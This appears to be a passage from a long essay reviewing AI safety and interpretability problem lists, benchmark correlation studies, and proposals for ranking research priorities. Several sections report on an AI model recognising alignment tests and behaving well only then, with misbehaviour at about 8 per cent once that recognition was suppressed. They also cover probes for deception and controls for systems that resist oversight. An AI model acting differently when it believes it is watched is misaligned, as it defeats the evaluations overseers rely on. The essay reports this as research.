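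### The quieter history of side effects

Penalising an agent for changing its surroundings could reduce side effects, but Amodei and colleagues pointed out that the agent would also try to stop anyone else from changing those surroundings. The penalty could instead depend on how the outcome differs from what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. However, "doing nothing" is hard to define for a robot that is halfway through carrying a heavy box.

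*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) proposed a penalty for making other states of the world harder to reach. An agent that breaks a vase can't get back to a world in which the vase is whole. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) generalised this to a penalty for changing the agent's ability to achieve other goals. In simplified form, the agent's score for taking action a in state s is

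R(s, a) − λ Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Here R is the reward for the task, Qᵢ is how well the agent could go on to achieve the i-th other goal, ∅ is doing nothing, and λ sets how strict the penalty is. Breaking the vase incurs a penalty because it rules out every goal that needs a vase. Grabbing a lot of resources does too, because the penalty counts increases in ability as well as decreases.

Work of this kind has continued. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) reviewed the remaining difficulties. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) modeled an agent that learns its true objective only after a delay and should keep its options open until then. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaced the fixed λ with one that adjusts as the agent acts, which gives a guarantee about how often the agent breaks its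 limits.

Still, this has been a much smaller effort. In 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues gave unintended consequences their top rating for neglect and their lowest for tractability, and gave proxy gaming the middle rating for both. The most likely reason for the difference since then is commercial. A programming model that cheats on its tests is a worse product, so its developer has to deal with reward hacking regardless of the list. Side effects, by contrast, often harm someone other than the developer. Language models also learn from their training text that people dislike broken vases, which removes part of the original difficulty, although their behavior may not reflect it.

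### What a citation can't show

Later writers used the lists. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) calls the 2016 paper a landmark and discusses AI failures under its five headings. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) uses both lists to introduce AI safety. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, credit the 2016 paper with turning philosophers' worries about superintelligence into a technical agenda. They found 2,874 papers purely about safety among 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025.

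Citations and totals like this one cannot show that a list caused the research. AI systems became far more capable over the same period, which would have drawn people to safety research anyway, and some papers may cite a list in their introductions only as a courtesy. Some of the problems also had researchers already. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" says that safe exploration was arguably the most studied of its five problems, and it refers to an earlier informal discussion of side effects under the heading "low impact agents". The paper's clearest contribution may have been vocabulary. Research in 2025 and 2026 still uses "reward hacking", although "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" preferred "proxy gaming".

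### Failures outside the machine

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) compares three of the five problems with failures of real systems. Its strongest example is the Uber test car that killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The software did not identify a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk, and the driver meant to supervise it was looking at a phone. Uber's managers had a way to check on their drivers but rarely used it, and federal investigators blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture". In a fatal Tesla crash in May 2016, a month before the list came out, the driver could override the car but relied on it too much to be ready to do so.

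Their other cases are the Netflix Prize, which exposed private viewing records in an effort to improve recommendations, and IBM's Watson. A Texas cancer centre spent $62 million on a Watson system for recommending treatments. Privacy laws kept it from using patient records, so it relied on guidelines and journal articles, and doctors never trusted it enough to use it on patients. Raji and Dobbe conclude that the list concentrates on what developers control, such as the reward function, and neglects engineering practice and the people a system affects.

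The Uber case is convincing because managers might have prevented the death by using the tool they already had, without any new research. The Netflix and Watson cases fit less well. Netflix did harm by releasing data, not through an agent pursuing a goal, and Watson's trouble had at least as much to do with missing data as with the cost of oversight. Raji and Dobbe could answer that this poor fit is what they are criticizing.

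In the 2016 list's defence, Amodei and colleagues limited themselves to accidents in machine learning, named privacy, fairness and policy as separate problems, and warned that their methods would not replace testing. The 2021 list discusses regulation, competitive pressure and organisations that operate dangerous equipment safely, but its proposals for institutions are mostly machine-learning tools, which would not have made Uber's managers check on their drivers. The two sides of this argument, safety and ethics researchers, seldom work together. Roytburg and Miller found that 83 per cent of collaborations stay within one field.

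### Safety scores that rise by themselves

Another criticism came from Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), with Hendrycks himself as last author. In *Safetywashing*, they asked whether scores on safety benchmarks rise simply because models become more capable.

They began with the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, including mathematics and medical questions. They calculated the first principal component from these, which is the weighted combination of scores that varies most across the models. It captured about 71 per cent of the variation, and they used each model's value on it as its capability score. They then measured how closely each safety benchmark's ranking of the models matched their ranking by capability. A correlation of 100 per cent means the two rankings are identical, and −100 per cent means one is the reverse of the other. In every row below, a higher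 benchmark score means a safer model.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages (used in oversight experiments) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups of people alike in decisions | 33.2% |
| GCG attacks | Resisting automatically generated jailbreaks | −28.4% |
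| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge that could help make weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, the tests of general ability correlated with one another at 67.5 per cent on average. Around half the safety benchmarks tracked capability closely, so a company could train a larger model and advertise the result as progress on safety. The paper's term for this is safetywashing.

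Results on the TruthfulQA benchmark show how quickly a listed problem can change. In 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues cited it as evidence that language models repeat more misconceptions as they grow. Three years later, the more capable chat models did better on it. In tests of robustness in image models, accuracy on naturally difficult pictures had a 97.9 per cent correlation with general accuracy, but resistance to deliberate attacks did not improve with general accuracy. Ren and colleagues advise safety researchers to work on problems that will remain in larger models.

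Sometimes a better measure is enough to separate calibration from accuracy. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 70 per cent of the days they give a 70 per cent chance of rain. The popular Brier score mixes calibration with accuracy, and its correlation with accuracy across language models was 95.5 per cent. For a measure of calibration error alone, the correlation was 20.1 per cent.

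Ren and colleagues agree in principle that a correlated benchmark is still useful if researchers keep the model fixed and change only the safety method, but they think people soon ignore such rules. For example, they say Google DeepMind reported a test as a safety measure when its designers had meant it only as a point of comparison for a test of bias. They also accept that a property can be important even if the correlation is high, and that a low correlation isn't enough to make a benchmark good.

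Later results are more encouraging. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) found that models from different companies can have similar capability scores but different safety scores. Within companies, the correlation between capability and safety averaged close to zero. A developer's safety work therefore seems to matter. However, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), a study of 56 benchmarks, found that safety benchmarks with the same label don't consistently rank models in the same order, whereas capability benchmarks do. The paper cautions against blaming the benchmarks, because a safety concept may have several dimensions. If so, one heading on a problem list can cover largely unrelated problems, and progress on one is little evidence of progress on the others.

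### Problems that leaders can see

In November 2025, Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI risk, suggested that solving some safety problems could do harm. Dai calls a safety problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can readily see and understand it. They are unlikely to allow the release of an AI system while such a problem is obviously unsolved, so solving it brings the release forward and leaves less time for the problems they can't see. By this argument, a complete fix for reward hacking could make the world less safe. Dai thinks making hidden problems legible is more valuable than solving legible ones, and almost as good as solving the hidden problems themselves.

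Many readers doubted that leaders would wait. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, called itself "MechaHitler". If leaders don't wait, solving a legible problem removes that problem without speeding up deployment.

Paul Christiano, who wrote the 2016 list with five others, offers another reply in his defence of RLHF. As Dai restates it, aligning today's models may build the knowledge that researchers need for harder and less visible problems. Dai would ask in return whether there are even more obscure problems that are safer to work on. One reader distrusted any argument that opposes an improvement because other people would respond badly to it. Dai answered that people who build more capable AI could excuse their own work in the same way, since it too does harm only if others deploy it carelessly.

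The argument depends on how companies behave, which may vary between companies and over time. It is strongest against work on a problem that is the only thing holding back a release, and few of the problems on either list look like that.

### Writing for people who might not listen

Both lists were meant to recruit researchers, and this affected what they left out. In 2022, Hendrycks and a co-author published *Open Problems in AI X-Risk*, a companion post to the 2021 paper for readers already worried about existential risk (human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster). They explained that much of the paper's academic audience would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk.

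The two versions differ most on power-seeking. The 2021 paper mentions it in passing, as one of the unintended goals that might emerge in a system. The post puts it first, gives it the top rating for importance, and explains that a misaligned system with enough power could permanently disempower humanity. Researchers choosing a topic can also find objections to each problem in the post, such as which military would want an AI that limits its own power, and a discussion of whether progress would make AI more capable in general.

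A careful reader could still infer the concerns behind the academic paper. It says that it emphasises long-term risks, and its appendix rates importance by how far progress would reduce the risk of "permanent catastrophes".

Leaving out extinction made it easier to join the research. A student could work on detecting unusual inputs without defending a view about the end of humanity to a supervisor, and the work might be just as good. People credit Hilbert's list with conferring this kind of respectability, which a new field needed more than mathematics did.

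The drawback is that people who don't know what a problem is for may solve a version of it that doesn't help. Ren and colleagues think this happened with scalable oversight, where many methods turned out to improve question answering in general. Recruiting also favours problems that suit a quick experiment, which are likely to be the legible ones. Publishing the fuller account separately was a reasonable compromise, but the account appeared months later, on a forum that most of the paper's intended readers had no reason to visit.

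## Interpretability lists and the question of who chooses the problems

Interpretability is the study of how to understand what happens inside a trained AI model. Its mechanistic branch tries to work out which algorithm a neural network's millions or billions of numbers implement, a bit like recovering a program's source code from the finished software. This branch has two well-known problem lists. Neel Nanda wrote one alone, and 29 people, including Nanda, signed the other. The two lists allow a fairly direct comparison of one person's choices with a committee's.

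### One researcher's list

Nanda, who now leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, began publishing *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* in December 2022. He wrote mainly for newcomers who wanted to know where to start. The problems fall into nine areas, including small language models, image models and how abilities appear during training. For each area, he explained why he cared about it and gave practical advice before listing the problems.

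Hilbert wanted a problem to be hard but not inaccessible. Nanda graded the problems on his list from A to D, mostly by how long he thought each would take. An A problem should take a beginner with some preparation between a few days and two weeks, and a B problem at least several weeks. A C problem could fill an internship of two or three months. A D problem is only a rough idea that someone has to turn into a project plan before starting. Nanda called the grades rough guesses. He also put stars on the problems that excited him, which he judged "entirely subjectively".

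One sample problem is to reverse engineer a tiny network that adds five-digit numbers. Researchers had already done this for modular addition, which is arithmetic on a clock face, where 9 + 5 = 2. To their surprise, the network represented numbers as angles on a circle and combined them using trigonometry. Nanda asked whether a network doing ordinary addition uses a similar method. It might, because each digit also wraps around at ten, but ordinary addition also requires carrying. He also pointed out that such a network learns each digit in a separate sudden jump, and asked why.

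It is hard to say how much of the list people completed. Jay Bailey made a spreadsheet of every problem, where researchers could find collaborators and see existing work, but Nanda's introduction gives no tally of solutions. A tally might not mean much, because some of the problems, such as searching a large model for neurons that represent complex concepts, have no natural end. Nanda also told readers that a failed project was "still a big win" if they learned from it, so the number of people who became competent researchers would be a better measure of the list than the number of problems solved.

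In July 2024, about 19 months after publishing the list, Nanda added a note calling it "fairly out of date". He no longer recommended it as a source of problems to work on, partly because it left out work on sparse autoencoders, which he then considered one of the more interesting areas.

### Twenty-nine authors and one synthesis

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) covers the field for people already working in it. Its authors came from 18 organisations, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, combined their views into one review on behalf of the funder Schmidt Sciences, and warned that the review did not necessarily reflect the views of any individual author. Neither Nanda's introduction nor the main text of the review mentions Hilbert.

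The review divides its problems into methods, applications, and social and technical questions. The methods problems concern taking a network apart, describing the parts and checking the descriptions. The applications include monitoring AI systems for dangerous reasoning, predicting what they will do in new situations, and learning science from models that contain knowledge people lack. The social and technical questions include how governments could use the results.

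A central problem in the first group is how to divide a network into parts that make sense on their own. Individual neurons often don't work as these parts, because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated things. A popular explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own pattern across many neurons. The patterns overlap, but they interfere little with each other if only a few concepts are active at once.

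A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that tries to separate these patterns. It takes a list of activity levels x from inside the model and rebuilds it from a few entries in a large dictionary. In a common version, training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

Here x̂ is the rebuilt activity, fᵢ is how strongly the autoencoder uses entry i (never less than zero), and λ sets the size of the penalty for using entries. If the method works, each entry corresponds to a concept a person can recognise.

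Sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into entries from a learned dictionary, work only partly. Sharkey and colleagues report a test in which researchers replaced some of GPT-4's internal activity with a reconstruction from a dictionary of 16 million entries. The model then predicted text only as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. A bigger and sparser dictionary reduces the error, but at the extreme every example gets its own entry, which explains nothing. The entries also depend on the training text. Autoencoders trained on general text usually lack a good entry for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on chats have one.

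The field also lacks a satisfying formal definition of a "feature", the thing each entry should capture. Without one, researchers might not recognise the correct way to divide up a network, whereas a working recipe for Hilbert's tenth problem would have been recognisable without a formal definition of a recipe. The review avoids the need for one by defining understanding as the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve some other practical goal. Researchers can test this, but the definition doesn't specify how much prediction is enough.

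The review also needed updating. Its journal version, published in September 2025, eight months after the first version, added a call to explore very different ways of dividing up networks, such as analysing the model's fixed parameters instead of its changing activity.

### How quickly the priorities changed

Nanda's team spent much of 2024 on the sparse autoencoders that his list had left out, and later decided that it had made significant tactical errors. It had measured progress by how accurately an autoencoder reconstructed a model's internal activity from a given number of dictionary entries. The scores improved, but the team couldn't say how much a lower error mattered. It learned more from testing predictions that could turn out to be false. For example, it predicted that a classifier built from a few dictionary entries would handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary classifier,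 which was mostly false. The autoencoders were still useful for finding things in a model that nobody had thought to look for.

Neel Nanda had been growing more pessimistic about ambitious interpretability since mid-2024, according to *Neel Nanda*, a profile by the research training programme MATS. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him in July 2025, reported that Nanda thought the most ambitious version of the field was "probably dead". In a talk that December, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) explained that his team had stopped aiming for a complete account of a network and would now judge its work by proxy tasks, which are measurable tasks chosen because success at them would be real evidence of progress towards safe AI.

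His main example came from Anthropic. When the company ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to zero. The model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well when it noticed one. Jack Lindsey, who also co-wrote the 2025 review, and his team found a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponded to recognising tests and subtracted it. The model then misbehaved about 8 per cent of the time. The team needed only a simple tool and a very incomplete understanding of the model.

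By this standard, complete reverse engineering and better dictionaries for their own sake have become less important. Problems like five-digit addition are still good practice, which is mostly why Nanda recommended them in 2022. Monitoring has become more important. One method that takes little compute is a probe, a simple classifier that checks a model's internal activity for signs of, say, deception. Sharkey and colleagues had already listed as an open problem that probes can detect something that merely tends to accompany the concept. This problem matters more now that companies might rely on probes to catch misbehaviour.

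Models that reason at length before answering have also raised problems that Nanda did not anticipate in his 2022 list. Most interpretability methods examine a single step, which produces one word or part of a word, but these models may take thousands of steps. One newer approach restarts a model's reasoning 100 times from just before a sentence and 100 times from just after it. If the share of correct answers differs between the two sets, the sentence probably mattered.

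Other researchers disagree with the pivot. Leo Gao, the first author of the GPT-4 experiment, still argues for understanding networks fully, from the bottom up. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* finds both positions partly right but incomplete. Goodfire, an interpretability company, wants to use knowledge of a model's parts to control what the model learns during training, which makes the old problem of finding those parts more important. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and the first author of the 2016 safety list, has called understanding these models a task of "overriding importance".

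*The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects to judging interpretability by a chosen downstream measure. A reader of the DeepMind announcement similarly argued that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how their theories would change the world. Hilbert also thought the value of a problem was hard to judge in advance. This is a good reason for some people to follow their curiosity, but it doesn't help anyone choose between two problems they are curious about. DeepMind's team spent a year improving reconstruction scores without finding out whether it was making progress.

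Dan Hendrycks, the first author of the 2021 safety list, said he had left interpretability off that list because he was sceptical of the mechanistic approach, and that the outcome was entirely foreseeable. His scepticism has some merit for the ambitious version of that approach. But the Sonnet 4.5 result is the sort of monitoring he called for in his own list, and researchers got it by looking inside the model.

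### Problems that nobody can state yet

In 2026 a group at Oxford published a list of open problems in managing the risks of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. The list cites Hilbert as an example of how other disciplines have advanced by setting out their problems, and the review by Sharkey and colleagues as a recent example in AI. It uses the word "problem" much more loosely than Hilbert did, to include even productive disagreements and challenges that people will have to manage indefinitely.

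The group went through the standard stages of risk management, from planning to mitigation, and sorted the problems it found by what stands in the way:

- Researchers do not agree on the science or the technical method.
- AI companies' practices conflict with established risk management, or the new technology challenges its assumptions.
- People agree on what to do, and it fits the established frameworks, but organisations do it badly or not at all.

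More research won't help much with the last kind, which would include Uber's neglect of checks on its drivers. The Oxford list is better on this point than the machine-learning lists were, because it includes the people or organisations that should work on each problem and leaves the solutions to them.

The group also keeps an online repository that it can update, as Levine does for his mathematical problems. It warns readers not to assume that an area with few listed problems is healthy. Many problems become visible only after a lot of progress, so a list may be short because nobody understands the area well enough to say what is wrong.

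This warning also applies to the interpretability lists. Nanda chose concrete problems that beginners could make progress on, and said he had left out many important but less concrete directions. A funder who divided money according to the number of problems in each area would therefore favour the areas that researchers already understood best.

### A conference and an auction

In 2026, Ben Pomeranz proposed that leading researchers, thinkers and funders meet for a day or more to produce "Hilbert problems for AIS" (AI safety). The participants would work in areas as different as China policy, grassroots organising and the mathematics of learning. They would present their best arguments for their own area, then talk in pairs to find out exactly where they disagree.

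Each participant would also propose outcomes that others could verify. "Scalable oversight" would be too vague. An acceptable outcome would specify which monitoring system must cover what percentage of which operations inside an AI company. Pomeranz called this a bad example, meant only to show the direction. If an outcome was still unclear, other participants would challenge it and help improve the wording.

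Participants might then hold a kind of auction, saying what they would pay for each outcome, perhaps as a percentage of what Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) will spend from 2026 to 2028. Forecasters would estimate the money and labour each outcome would require. Dividing value by cost would give a ranking, which the organisers would publish on a short web page, with the supporting arguments in a longer document. Funders might offer prizes for some outcomes.

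Pomeranz has low confidence in the details. The event might be hard to structure, and it would take up a lot of valuable time. It might also stop researchers from finding ideas that nobody at the conference had thought of. Pomeranz doubts this would do much harm, because people who already ignore the consensus would probably go on ignoring it. That may be true of established researchers, but a ranked list with money attached would mainly redirect newcomers and funders. In December 2022 one of the best-placed people in interpretability listed 200 problems and missed the method that would dominate the field within two years, and there is no obvious reason why bidders at an auction would have thought of it.

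A reader asked whether the Singapore Consensus, a list of research priorities from a meeting in Singapore in 2025 and another in 2026, already did this job. Pomeranz, who had only skimmed it, found it aimed at the public and "everything-bagel-y", with proposals that were too broad. Pomeranz also thought most of its seven areas had little to do with existential risk. The areas were cyber misuse, biological and chemical weapons, child safety, mental health and consumer protection, AI agents in the economy, openly released models, and loss of control.

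The seven areas come from a summary for policymakers. The main report, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), instead has chapters on risk assessment, building trustworthy systems, control and societal resilience. It has separate sections on assessing the risk of losing control and on controlling highly capable systems. One of the three research priorities it highlights for 2026 is finding tests and controls that still work on AI systems that resist oversight. Existential risk is therefore more prominent in the report than a count of the seven areas suggests.

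Pomeranz is right that the proposals are broad. The summary lists "harder cyber capability evaluations" without specifying how hard. It also lists methods for removing dangerous knowledge from openly released models, without specifying how much retraining the removal should survive. An auction would need those numbers. But more than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including staff from competing American and Chinese companies and from government institutes, and the project was partly meant to find research that rivals could cooperate on. A precise ranking would probably have made it harder for them to agree. The breadth is also informative in places. On sexual images of children, Casper and Mindermann judge the science comparatively mature and see standards and adoption as the main obstacles, so this is largely a failure of implementation, the last kind on the Oxford list.

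### Taste, upkeep and prizes

A list by one person is easier to learn from when it goes wrong. Nanda's readers knew whose taste they were following, and when he changed his mind he said so at the top of the page. The 29-author review covered far more, and it already included the monitoring problems that became more important after DeepMind's pivot. This is only modest evidence of foresight, because a list that includes almost everything will probably include whatever becomes important later. Still, broad coverage protects a field against one person's blind spot. It may be most useful to publish a broad review with signed rankings by several of its authors, so that readers can see where the rankings differ and check years later who chose well.

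Pomeranz's auction would provide something like those rankings, though each bid would need to identify the bidder, because participants would often be bidding on their own line of work. A high average bid could just mean that many participants work on the same thing. Hilbert could rely on his personal authority, but a conference would depend on the authority of its attendees, so whoever invited them would have a lot of influence over the result.

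Because the field changes so fast, an updated list is more useful for choosing a project now. But historians can still assess Hilbert's choices because the 1900 text stays the same, whereas editors of an online list can delete its failures without readers noticing. The Singapore meetings address this by publishing dated editions. Singapore AISI's *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) called the first edition "a living document", and anyone can compare it with the second, which made societal resilience a fourth area because preventing harm had not been enough. Online repositories could keep a similar record by leaving abandoned problems on display with the reason for dropping them.

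Prizes are harder to get right because they need an exact success criterion before the work begins. If a funder in 2023 had offered a prize for a sparse autoencoder with a much lower reconstruction error, somebody might well have won it, but DeepMind's experience suggests that the field would have learned little. A prize for a model with no misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's tests would have been worse, since Sonnet 4.5 met that criterion by recognising the tests. Both outcomes are verifiable in Pomeranz's sense. Prizes also favour legible problems, which companies already have reasons to solve.

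Prizes offered in advance suit questions like Levine's about FairBot, which a proof can settle. For interpretability, a funder might do better to reward work once other researchers depend on it, although that is little help to a newcomer who needs a salary in the meantime.
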